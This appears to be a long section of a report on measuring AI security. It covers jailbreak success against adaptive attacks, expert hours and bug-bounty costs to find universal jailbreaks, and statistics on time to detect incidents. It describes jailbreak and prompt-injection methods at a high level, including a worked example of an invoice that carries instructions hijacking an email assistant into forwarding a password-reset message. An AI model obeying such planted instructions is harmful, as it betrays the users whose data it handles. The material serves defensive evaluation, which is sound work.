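A replay test uses only known attacks, and the defenders may have built their defenses around them. A real attacker who fails will try something else, so a program can block nearly all known attacks and still be easy to beat. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an AI engineering consortium, mentions that developers may train a system to recognize the marks of a known jailbreak and refuse any prompt that has them, even a harmless one. Such a system scores well on known jailbreaks, but an attacker can beat it with a prompt that lacks those marks.

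A more demanding test gives skilled people a goal, lets them change their methods as they go, and records how much time or money they spend before they succeed. This test comes closest to directly measuring how hard the defenses are to beat, but it is expensive and its results are easy to misread.

### The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests, but attacks adapted to the defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For one defense, the attack success rate on the same benchmark rose from 2 to 96 percent. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together found a way past every defense they faced.

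These figures are worst cases by design, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and tested whether each defense could withstand them at all. They say they did not study how hard any defense was to break, so an attack that needs a day on a cluster of machines counts the same as one that needs a minute. A defense that failed may still have made attacks much harder, and the researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The study is a strong reason to distrust a low attack success rate measured with fixed attacks, but it can't show which of the 12 defenses is best.

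Newer models show the same pattern at much lower success rates. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco (2026) ran four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. The attacks still drew 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, mostly through adaptive attacks. The attacking model found these answers within one or two revisions, without help from a human expert. A team that tested either model only with fixed attacks would have missed most of its remaining weakness.

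A fixed set of attacks shows whether a vendor has dealt with old problems. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) counts how many jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, an AI bug-bounty program, worked on successive Claude models. The number fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, although 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 during the test, so 11 is a minimum. That is a large improvement against known attacks, but it doesn't measure how long a skilled person would need to find a new one. Researchers began studying that question long before language models existed.

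### Effort as a measure of security

Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by the average time it runs before failing. In security, a long time without a breach may mean only that nobody attacked, so several researchers in the 1990s proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from experiments in which people broke into computers with permission. In the experiment the paper describes, undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded what they did. From the data, Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized that attacks have three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and then mostly by luck. In the standard phase they use known methods, and in the innovative phase they have to invent new ones.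 Judging a system by such an experiment assumes that students behave enough like real attackers and that their working hours are a fair measure of effort.

A replay test covers only the standard phase. If a team blocks all the known methods, it forces attackers into the innovative phase, but it still doesn't know how long that phase will last.

A French research group tried to calculate effort from a system's weaknesses. Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996), in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, drew a system as a privilege graph. Each point is a set of access rights that an attacker might hold, and each arrow is a weakness that leads from one set to another. They then turned the graph into a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position. The mean effort to security failure is the average effort an attacker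 spends on the way from a starting point to the target. From any position, it is

The mean effort an attacker needs from a given point is the mean effort to take the next step plus the mean effort remaining after it. The first part is 1 ÷ (sum of the rates of the available steps). The second part is the sum, over those steps, of the chance of taking each step × the mean effort from where it leads.

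A step's rate is 1 divided by the average effort that step takes on its own. The chance that an attacker takes the step is its rate divided by the sum of the rates of all the steps available.

Suppose an outsider wants the password-reset message in the earlier example. Hijacking the email assistant takes 8 hours on average, and getting the message from there takes 2 more. Another route is to steal an employee's password, which takes 24 hours, and then get past the second login check, which takes 10 more. The first steps succeed at rates of 1/8 and 1/24 per hour, which add up to 1/6, so one of them works after 6 hours on average. Three times out of four, hijacking the assistant works first. The mean effort is 6 + (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 10 hours.

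If the team closes the route through the assistant, the mean effort rises to 24 + 10 = 34 hours. If it closes only the password route, the mean effort stays at 8 + 2 = 10 hours. A count of closed findings would not show that this second fix removes a real weakness without making the average attack harder.

Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche (1999), in *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security*, used effort measures of this kind to monitor a large working system for nearly two years. The result depends on a complete list of weaknesses and a realistic effort for each, and nobody has either for attacks on AI agents. The calculation also assumes an exponential distribution, so an attacker who has spent 20 hours on a step is no closer to success than one who has just begun. But people learn as they work, and some get stuck permanently, and *A Quantitative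 Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* warns that this assumption may not hold for security.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, times how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse from the earlier system and just over 7 hours to get them from the later one, about 40 times as long.

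The two attacks belong to different phases in Jonsson and Olovsson's scheme. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new method. Part of the 40-fold increase in time therefore came from fixing a known weakness, a gain any developer can get once. Another 40-fold increase would have to come from making new attack methods harder to invent.

AISI also doesn't name the two systems or state how many people tested them, so some of the difference between them may come from the developer or the tester. AISI's Xander Davies, who presented the same figures in a talk (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*), called attack time a "pretty rough metric." The times also vary greatly within a single period.

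| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The time an attacker needs has to be reported with the category of request, because developers have put most of their safeguard effort into a few dangerous subjects. Someone who compared the time for biological requests on one model with the time for other harmful requests on its successor could wrongly conclude that safeguards had collapsed. Likewise, if a company's own testers need ten hours to make the email assistant forward a message, the company still knows little about how long it would take to make the assistant write a false summary.

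AISI's results from 2026 concern requests for help with cyberattacks, so they don't extend the biological series. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI mitigated the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Blocking one reported attack doesn't show that the next will take longer to find, so a team that has made such a fix needs to time a new attempt.

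By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Recording only whether its testers succeeded would therefore have shown no progress, even though the time they needed had risen from minutes to hours on some systems.

### Prices and bug bounties

Testers can also measure effort in money. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of finding and exploiting a weakness in it. Schechter proposed estimating it with public rewards. If a company offers $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product and someone delivers one, the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000. The company can also offer $20,000 for every distinct weakness in its own product and repair each one. Once the reports stop, it can claim a cost to break of at least $20,000. It can start with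 a low reward and raise it over time to avoid paying $20,000 for weaknesses that someone would have reported for $500.

The upper limit assumes that whoever sells to the company would have sold to a criminal at the same price, but many honest researchers wouldn't. The lower limit assumes that everyone who could find a weakness for less than $20,000 hears about the offer and takes it, and that the company has fixed everything reported. For AI systems, fixing everything reported is the hardest condition to meet, because a developer can block a particular jailbreak while the model remains vulnerable to variations of it.

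Actual sale prices are even harder to interpret. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) credits Schechter's thesis with the term "market price of vulnerability" and gives the example of a Windows flaw, for which Russian sellers supplied an exploit to anyone with $4,000. A seller with several buyers can charge each much less than the flaw cost to find, so the $4,000 price may greatly understate the effort it took.

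AI developers now run bug bounties that follow part of Schechter's plan, though the published results are more often in hours and attempts than in dollars. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight test questions. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that did so on all eight.

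| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads answers in context | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single flaw. If the production version were as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 serious flaws on average, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and the classifiers protected different models.

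Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total, and the one serious flaw they found in the production version took 30 hours to find. Because the 30 hours cover only the successful attack, the average of about 1,736 hours per serious flaw is a better measure of how hard the search was, though one success is too few for a reliable average.

Anthropic tested its own product here, but Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though nobody in the program did. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a winner therefore sets a lower limit on the effort an attacker needs only for the people who took part and the tools they had.

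*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal combination of known jailbreak techniques. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas. The team built 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced tester put together 500 more. The team based its cost estimate on the results from the random combinations.

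| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by the expert | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large to be due to sampling, and all four models faced the same attacks. The exact prices are less reliable. Against Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would need far fewer tries than the price implies. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

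Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target, because these cost too much to run at that scale, so the $14,000 for Fable 5 is a minimum for fixed attacks only. Franco got harmful answers from the same model cheaply with adaptive attacks. The results are compatible because Franco counted single answers, while FAR.AI required a method that works repeatedly. But a buyer who saw only one of the results would get the wrong impression of the model.

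### When the testers get better tools

The time an attack takes depends on the attacker's tools as well as the defenses. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test in which experts use such a tool isn't comparable with one in which they work by hand.

Suppose a company times its testers every year. Last year the median expert took 2 hours to hijack the email assistant without AI tools. This year it took 10 hours, with tools that make the testers four times as fast.

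| | Last year's defenses | This year's defenses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI tools | 2 hours (measured) | 40 hours (calculated) | 20 times |
| Attackers with AI tools | 30 minutes (calculated) | 10 hours (measured) | 20 times |

For equally equipped attackers, the defenses are 20 times as hard to beat. The measured time rose only fivefold because the tools divided the attackers' work by 4. The fivefold figure is still useful because it describes the net change for attackers who acquired the tools over the same year. To judge how exposed it is today, the company should use the 10 hours, since it has to assume that attackers have the tools too.

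Without a record of the tools the testers used, nobody could separate the effect of the tools from the effect of changes in the defenses. If the defenses had stayed the same, the median would have dropped from 2 hours to 30 minutes, and the company might have blamed its engineers for a decline that never happened. If the testers had used the tools last year and worked by hand this year, the median would have quadrupled with no change in the defenses, and the program would have seemed to improve.

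The record should include each tool's name and version and the amount spent on computing, because an automated attack may take an hour of a person's time and $2,000 of machine time. The factor of four also needs evidence. A tool may be very good at finding variations of old attacks but nearly useless against a new approval step, so one factor may not fit both columns of the table. The best solution is to keep a working copy of last year's system and have some of this year's testers attack it with this year's tools, though this won't be possible if the vendor has withdrawn the old model.

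Davies says that in two years of testing, each advance by the defenders has led his team to develop more sophisticated attacks. A program should expect its own testers to improve too, even without new software, as they learn the system. Rotating in a few people who have never seen the system gives a rough check on how much of a change in the testers' times comes from familiarity.

### Few testers and unfinished attacks

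Effort tests usually involve only a few people, some of whom run out of time. Suppose five experts attack the email assistant for up to 40 hours each. Three succeed, after 4, 9 and 15 hours. The other two reach the limit without succeeding, so their results are recorded as "more than 40 hours" rather than as 40 hours or as missing data.

| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the successes | 9.3 hours | Only the testers who succeeded |
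| Median of all five | 15 hours | A typical expert |
| Total hours ÷ successes | 36 hours | Average effort per success, if the chance per hour is constant |
| Fastest tester | 4 hours | The best attacker in this group |

The average time among successful testers is the worst of these summaries, because it can fall when the defenses improve. If better defenses had also stopped the tester who succeeded in 15 hours, the average would have dropped to 6.5 hours. The median would have risen to "more than 40 hours," which is the correct way to report a test that most testers failed to finish.

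Even the median is very uncertain with five testers. If they are a random sample of experts, there is a 94 percent chance that the true median lies between the fastest and slowest results, here 4 hours and more than 40. A rise from 15 to 22 hours the following year would be no evidence of improvement. A rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is much more convincing even from a small group, although with one tester on each system it could be partly due to skill or luck.

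The median time also doesn't show how little effort a successful attack can take. Only one attacker has to succeed, so Schechter's definition uses the lowest cost for anyone. The fastest tester's time is closer to that measure, but it tends to fall as more people take part, so it is comparable only between groups of the same size and similar skill. A report can avoid choosing a single number by listing each tester's time, experience and knowledge of the defenses, which takes only a few lines.

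Cost limits how often a program can run these tests. The five testers in the example worked 108 hours on one goal against one system, which comes to $16,200 at $150 an hour. Few companies will pay that every quarter for each critical category. A reasonable plan is to time experts once or twice a year on the one or two attacks that would do the most harm, and to run the cheaper replay tests in between. The company can also reduce the cost by ending each test once the tester has spent as much effort as it wants attackers to need. If it only needs to know whether hijacking the assistant takes an expert more than 10 hours, it can stop every test at 10 hours.

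## Incident records and the mean time to detect

Expert tests are too expensive to run often, but real attacks provide data all year, and most programs keep a record of each incident they handle. A program can use these records to calculate its mean time to detect, provided it knows when each attack began and when someone recognized it. A hypothetical quarter with four incidents shows the difficulty.

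| Incident | Start of the attack | First noticed by | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked email assistant | Known from the mail log | An analyst | 4 hours |
| Stolen agent token | Known from login records | An analyst | 20 hours |
| Mass queries to copy a model | Estimated from a rise in traffic | An analyst | 6 days |
| Altered document in the retrieval data | Unknown, earlier than the oldest log | A customer | At least 90 days |

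The first three incidents took an average of 2.3 days to detect. Including the altered document raises the average to at least 24 days. A program will report the lower figure if it leaves out incidents with unknown start dates or incidents reported by customers.

### When the attack began

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) recommend that organizations keep their mean time to detect as low as possible. They also recommend that each organization set targets that fit the risks of its system, review them periodically and decide in advance what happens when it misses one, such as an outside audit. They concede that some harms from AI are intangible, spread over many people or slow to develop, and so have no clear onset and may take longer to detect. They still want organizations to shorten the time to detect these harms.

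An altered document that slightly slants an assistant's answers for months is one such case, because no single answer does obvious harm. Another is copying a model through its query interface, because the attacker's first query looks like any other customer's and the copy becomes useful only after many thousands more queries.

Time to detect is also harder to measure when agents save notes for later tasks, because an attack can begin well before it does harm. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory on March 1, the agent acts on it on March 20 and the team recognizes the attack on March 22, the program has overlooked the planted text for 21 days and the harm has gone on for 2. Since time to detect runs from the start of the attack, the average should include the 21 days, but the record should contain both the date the instruction was planted and the date the agent acted on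 it.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which the reporter marks an incident's start and detection dates as known, estimated or unknown. They point out that the European Commission's template for serious AI incidents has fields for start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them.

A program that averages only incidents with known start dates will probably leave out its longest ones, because the evidence of when they began is often gone. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes malware that stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days at companies that typically keep logs for 90 days (Kutscher, 2026). An investigator there can record only "at least 90 days." Entering exactly 90 days would understate the time, but leaving the incident out would distort the average even more.

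The mean also depends on what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Suppose a program took 10 days to recognize each of nine attacks, and 4 hours to recognize a tenth in which the same invoice hijacked the assistants of 50 employees. The mean is 9 days if the invoice counts as one incident and 40 hours if it counts as 50.

### What counts as detection, and by whom

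Security software flags far more events than anyone can investigate. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the company's threat hunters receive more than 14 million automated leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, about one for every 140,000 leads. If the first automated flag counted as detection, a program could report a detection time of seconds for an attack that nobody noticed for a month.

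Even if the clock stops only when a person recognizes the incident, people disagree about the times. Courtney Nash, who runs a public database of software incidents, calls durations "fuzzy on both ends" (Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*). Some start and end times come from software and others from whoever filled in the form, and possibly nobody corrected them later. Nash says some incidents have negative durations. If someone who didn't work on the incident set both times from the logs, there would be less guesswork and less temptation to make the times look better.

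Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, not only attacks, and the people reporting them may have included the provider's own engineers.

*Incident Metrics*, from the software company GitLab, counts a service incident as internally detected only if a linked alert fired at or before the moment someone opened the incident. Incidents that staff open by hand don't count, even if someone links an alert afterwards. The rule is a good measure of automatic detection, but it groups incidents that employees notice with those that customers report. An AI security program can avoid this by recording whether the first notice came from an alert, a member of staff or an outsider.

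The mean time to detect should include attacks that outsiders report. If a team recognizes eight attacks after 1 day each and customers report four more after 30 days each, the mean is 10.7 days. Leaving out the customers' reports cuts it to 1 day, and attacks that customers find first no longer count against the program.

### Attacks missing from the record

Incident records include only the attacks that somebody recognized, so better detection can raise the mean time to detect. A program might recognize ten attacks after 2 days each and miss five others. If the team then starts to log its agents' tool calls, searches the older data and finds the five, each 60 days old, the mean rises from 2 days to about 21.

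| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized attacks | 10 | 15 |
| Mean time to detect | 2 days | 21.3 days |
| Median time to detect | 2 days | 2 days |
| Attacks still unnoticed | 5 | 0 |

The mean is now (10 × 2 + 5 × 60) ÷ 15, or about 21 days. A board that sees only this number would conclude that detection has become ten times slower, when the team has just removed five intruders.

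The mean may never return to 2 days. Suppose the new logging lets the team detect, after 10 days, the kind of attack it used to miss. A quarter with five of these and ten ordinary attacks that still average 2 days has a mean of 4.7 days. The earlier mean covered only the attacks that were easy to detect. A team told to lower its mean could do so by switching off the new logging, so a target for time to detect needs a second measure that gets worse when attacks go unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues ask organizations to reduce both the time to detect and the likelihood that incidents go undetected, but a program can't estimate that likelihood from its incident records alone.

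Mandiant's figures for general IT show a similar effect. The median dwell time, or how long intruders were present before anyone detected them, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of cases in which the victim itself found the first evidence rose from 43 to 52 percent. Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median largely to handling more long-running intrusions. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs under false identities. Mandiant sees only the victims who hire it, so its median can rise because its mix of cases changes, even if no company has become slower at detecting intrusions.

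### Davidovič's simulation

Even a complete record may contain too few incidents to show an improvement. In 2021, Štěpán Davidovič of Google tested this for mean time to recovery, the average time to restore a service after an outage. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random samples many times and counts how often each result occurs. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.)

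Davidovič drew two groups of incidents from each of three companies' outage records, shortened every incident in one group by 10 percent and compared the groups' average durations. Since the improvement was real in every run, a reliable measure would have shown it nearly every time. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) gives the numbers of incidents, and *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes the results.

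| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Runs in which the improved group had the worse average | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs in which the average fell by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

At Company B, a real 10 percent improvement looked like a decline in two runs out of five. Company C had more incidents, so it got the wrong answer less often, in one run out of five.

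The second row also shows how often an improvement would appear by chance. The improved group looks worse only when the other group's average was already more than 10 percent lower, by chance, before the improved group's times were shortened. With equal groups and no real change, a company would therefore see its average fall by more than 10 percent in 38, 40 or 20 percent of comparisons, and by some amount in about half.

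The simulation used times to recover from outages rather than times to detect attacks. Nash repeated it on public incident reports and got similar results. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable answer. The problem is probably worse for an AI security program, because few programs have 100 confirmed attacks a year and detection times are also very uneven.

Nash and several other specialists would drop the average altogether. De Vesine and Luck (2025), of the monitoring software company Datadog, say in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that mean time to recovery and raw incident counts produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives" when events are rare. Nash prefers to record how many people and teams an incident drew in, and to study near misses. These methods can teach a team a great deal about one incident, but they don't show whether attackers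 now go unnoticed for less time.

Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) makes a more basic objection, drawn from the statistician Walter Shewhart. Shewhart separated the routine variation of a stable process from exceptional variation with particular causes. A process with exceptional variation is unpredictable, so the average of past incidents doesn't predict the next ones. The objection seems strongest for a record that mixes different kinds of attack, such as injections that set off an alert in minutes and altered documents that stay in place for months. Separate figures for each type would be more stable, but each would be based on fewer incidents.

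### How many incidents it takes

Benninghoff agrees that companies should stop using the mean but thinks abandoning incident durations is a mistake. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, he asks how many incidents a company needs to see an improvement of a given size.

His simulation assumes that durations follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, so most incidents are fairly short and a few are very long. He set the parameters to resemble Company B, with half of all incidents resolved within 70 minutes and 95 percent within about 9 hours. He used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back, because one very long incident affects it less than the ordinary mean. A run counted as a success if the improved group had the lower geometric mean and the difference was significant at the 5 percent level in a standard test on the logarithms.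 Each result comes from 10,000 runs.

| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

At 100 incidents a year, a company would need 40 years of data before a change and 40 years after it to reliably detect a 10 percent reduction. It could detect a halving in two years, but its estimate of the improvement would still be rough. When the true reduction was 50 percent, the middle half of the runs showed reductions between 44 and 56 percent, and the full range was 7 to 74 percent. Benninghoff concludes that durations are most useful for comparisons across many companies, and that a single company can expect to see only changes of about half or more.

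His results depend on the log-normal assumption. He acknowledges that an analysis of Nash's database in 2022 found the pattern at some organizations but not others, and he suspects the exceptions had mixed different kinds of incident. He also holds the number of incidents constant, so his method would show no improvement if a program halved the number of successful attacks but took just as long to notice each one.

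An AI security program can do the same calculation for its own numbers without a simulation. Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithms of the detection times, and n the number of incidents in each quarter. The typical time, measured by the geometric mean, has to fall by a factor of at least

exp(1.96 × s × √(2/n))

for the difference between two quarters to be significant at the 95 percent level.

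An s of 1.5 is plausible for attacks and implies somewhat more spread than Benninghoff's 1.25 for outages. If the typical time to detect is 2 days, about two-thirds of attacks take between 11 hours and 9 days to detect, and one in 20 takes more than 24 days. With 12 incidents a quarter, √(2/12) is 0.41, so the exponent is 1.2 and the factor is 3.3. The last column of the table gives the true improvement a program needs for an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

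| Incidents per quarter | Measured fall that is significant | True fall with an 80% chance of showing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3-fold (70%) | 5.6-fold (82%) |
| 50 | 1.8-fold (44%) | 2.3-fold (57%) |
| 200 | 1.3-fold (25%) | 1.5-fold (34%) |

A program with 12 incidents a quarter could halve its typical detection time from 2 days to 1, a large improvement, and its quarterly figures probably wouldn't show it. Because the team must also estimate s from those few incidents, the true threshold is nearer 3.6-fold than 3.3-fold. Comparing whole years, with 48 incidents in each, lowers the threshold to a fall of about 45 percent. The ordinary mean would need nearly four times as many incidents as the geometric mean for the same precision.

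The formula treats the incidents in both quarters as fair samples of all attacks. It can't correct for attacks that nobody recognized, and discovering five old attacks could produce a "significant" decline.

### Medians and percentiles

The median, the detection time of the middle incident, is less sensitive to a few extreme cases. In the example of the five old attacks, it stayed at 2 days while the mean rose to 21. It can also be calculated when some start dates are unknown. For the four incidents at the beginning, the median is 3.4 days whether the altered document had been there for 90 days or 400.

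The same insensitivity is a weakness if the slow cases matter most. The slowest 40 percent of a program's detections could take twice as long without changing the median. A high percentile reported next to the median would show the slowdown. The 90th percentile is the time within which the program recognized 90 percent of the attacks, which is 60 days in the example of the old attacks. With only 12 incidents, however, it depends almost entirely on the slowest two.

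Neither measure solves the problem of having few incidents. According to Benninghoff's summary, Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile were also poor at revealing a 10 percent improvement. If detection times are log-normal, estimating the median takes about 57 percent more incidents than estimating the geometric mean with the same precision. The median is still the better headline figure for a board, because anyone can check it against the list of incidents.

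Grouping incidents by the quarter the attack began, instead of the quarter someone recognized it, keeps old attacks recognized late from distorting the current average. The five 60-day attacks would then raise the average for the earlier quarter, when the failure occurred. The most recent quarter's average will always look too good at first because it includes only attacks the program has already recognized, so the team has to update it as they recognize attacks that took longer to detect.

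### Exercises with a known start time

A program can be certain when an attack began if it starts the attack itself. In a timed exercise, the red team attacks the live system at a recorded time without warning the analysts, and someone notes when an analyst recognizes the attack. To test whether analysts detect an attack on the email assistant, the red team could put a fake password-reset message in a test employee's mailbox, then send an invoice containing instructions for the assistant to forward that message to an address the team controls. One manager has to know about the exercise so that they can stop the analysts from calling the police or shutting down the mail system.

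Unlike a replay test, an exercise on the live system includes the wait until somebody reads the alert, which accounted for most of the four hours in the earlier incident. Exercises should start at random times, including nights and weekends. If every exercise begins at 10 on a Tuesday morning, the results cover only the day shift, and the analysts will soon learn to expect it.

Exercises also reveal failures that never enter the incident record, because the red team knows which of its attacks the analysts missed. The miss rate gives a rough estimate of how many real attacks are missing from the record. If the analysts recognize 15 of 20 exercises and the record contains 12 real attacks, there may have been about 16 in total. With only 20 exercises, the plausible range is about 14 to 23. The estimate also assumes that real attacks are as easy to recognize as the red team's. Skilled attackers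 are probably harder to recognize, so the true total may well be higher.

Exercises can vary less than real attacks, which makes changes in detection time easier to see. With 12 exercises a quarter, the typical time must fall 3.3-fold for the change to show if s is 1.5, but only 2.2-fold if s is 1.0. A program that repeats the same few scenarios, however, measures its speed only on those scenarios, and its analysts will learn to recognize them.

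### Survival curves for open cases

Some exercises end before anyone recognizes the attack. Leaving them out would make the program look faster than it is. A survival curve, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes these exercises. It shows the share of attacks still unrecognized after a given time.

In the usual method, Kaplan–Meier, the share of attacks not yet recognized starts at 100 percent. Each time an analyst recognizes an attack, the team multiplies the share by 1 − (attacks recognized at that time ÷ attacks still running and unrecognized just before). An exercise that ends early counts as a running attack until it ends.

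Suppose a red team runs ten exercises. Analysts recognize six of them, after 1, 3, 5, 20, 48 and 100 hours. The red team stops two others after 12 hours because another team needs the test accounts, and the last two are still unrecognized after a week.

| Hours since the start | Running and unrecognized just before | Recognized | Share still unrecognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
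| 5 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| 48 | 4 | 1 | 42% |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 28% |

The curve first drops below 50 percent at 48 hours, which is the median time to detect. The median for the six recognized attacks alone is 12.5 hours, just over a quarter as long. The difference comes entirely from the four exercises that a list of detections would omit.

The method assumes that the reason for stopping an exercise is unrelated to how close the analysts were to recognizing it. If the red team stops whenever an analyst starts to look suspicious, the curve will be too pessimistic. The method can also use a real incident recorded as "at least 90 days" by treating it as unrecognized up to day 90. It can't include attacks that nobody knows about, so a curve drawn only from real incidents omits them, as the mean does.

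### Detection time and the attacker's speed

Whether four hours is a good time to detect depends on what an attacker can do in that time. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals who broke into ordinary computer networks in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to a second system, a period it calls breakout time. It describes this as 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data within four minutes.

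Mandiant measures a different interval, the time between a first group of criminals gaining access and a second group taking over. Kutscher reports that the median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection.

Both vendors drew these figures from their own cases in general IT, and both sell faster detection and response. The figures don't show how long attacks on AI agents take, although CrowdStrike also found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations. The breakout figure is also an average, so a few very slow or very fast intrusions can move it. In its later threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike began to count automated attacks together with manual ones. If it does the same for breakout time, the average could fall even if human attackers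 are no faster.

Mandiant's 14-day dwell time is a median and CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time, how long an intruder takes to reach other systems, is a mean. They also come from different sets of victims, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain, so in a typical case the intruder has time to reach other systems long before anyone notices.

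An attacker who hijacks an agent may not need a second system. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that went from taking over an employee's account to stealing data from online applications in under five minutes, without moving to another machine. The email assistant already has access to the mailbox, so a planted instruction could work at least as quickly. Cutting the time to detect from 4 hours to 1 would not stop the message from being forwarded, though it might leave the attacker less time to use the stolen password. Stopping the message requires an automatic control, such as the approval step for new addresses.

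Slow attacks leave more time to intervene. If copying a model takes 30 days of queries, a program that used to recognize the attempt after 40 days, too late to stop it, and now does so after 20 can cut the attacker off with a third of the work left. The programs in both examples would benefit from recording, for each incident and exercise, whether an analyst recognized the attack before the attacker reached the goal. The share of attacks recognized in time would rise from zero in the model-copying case and stay at zero for the forwarded message, even though the mean time to detect improved in both.

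## Remediation records, queue models and the gap register

Time to remediate starts when a team recognizes a weakness. Few AI weaknesses have a patch, so the team has to choose among several responses, most of which leave part of the weakness in place. The table shows the responses for the email assistant.

| Response | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Screen incoming mail for planted instructions | Instructions that the filter doesn't recognize |
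| Retraining | The vendor trains the model to ignore instructions in documents | A lower success rate, seldom zero |
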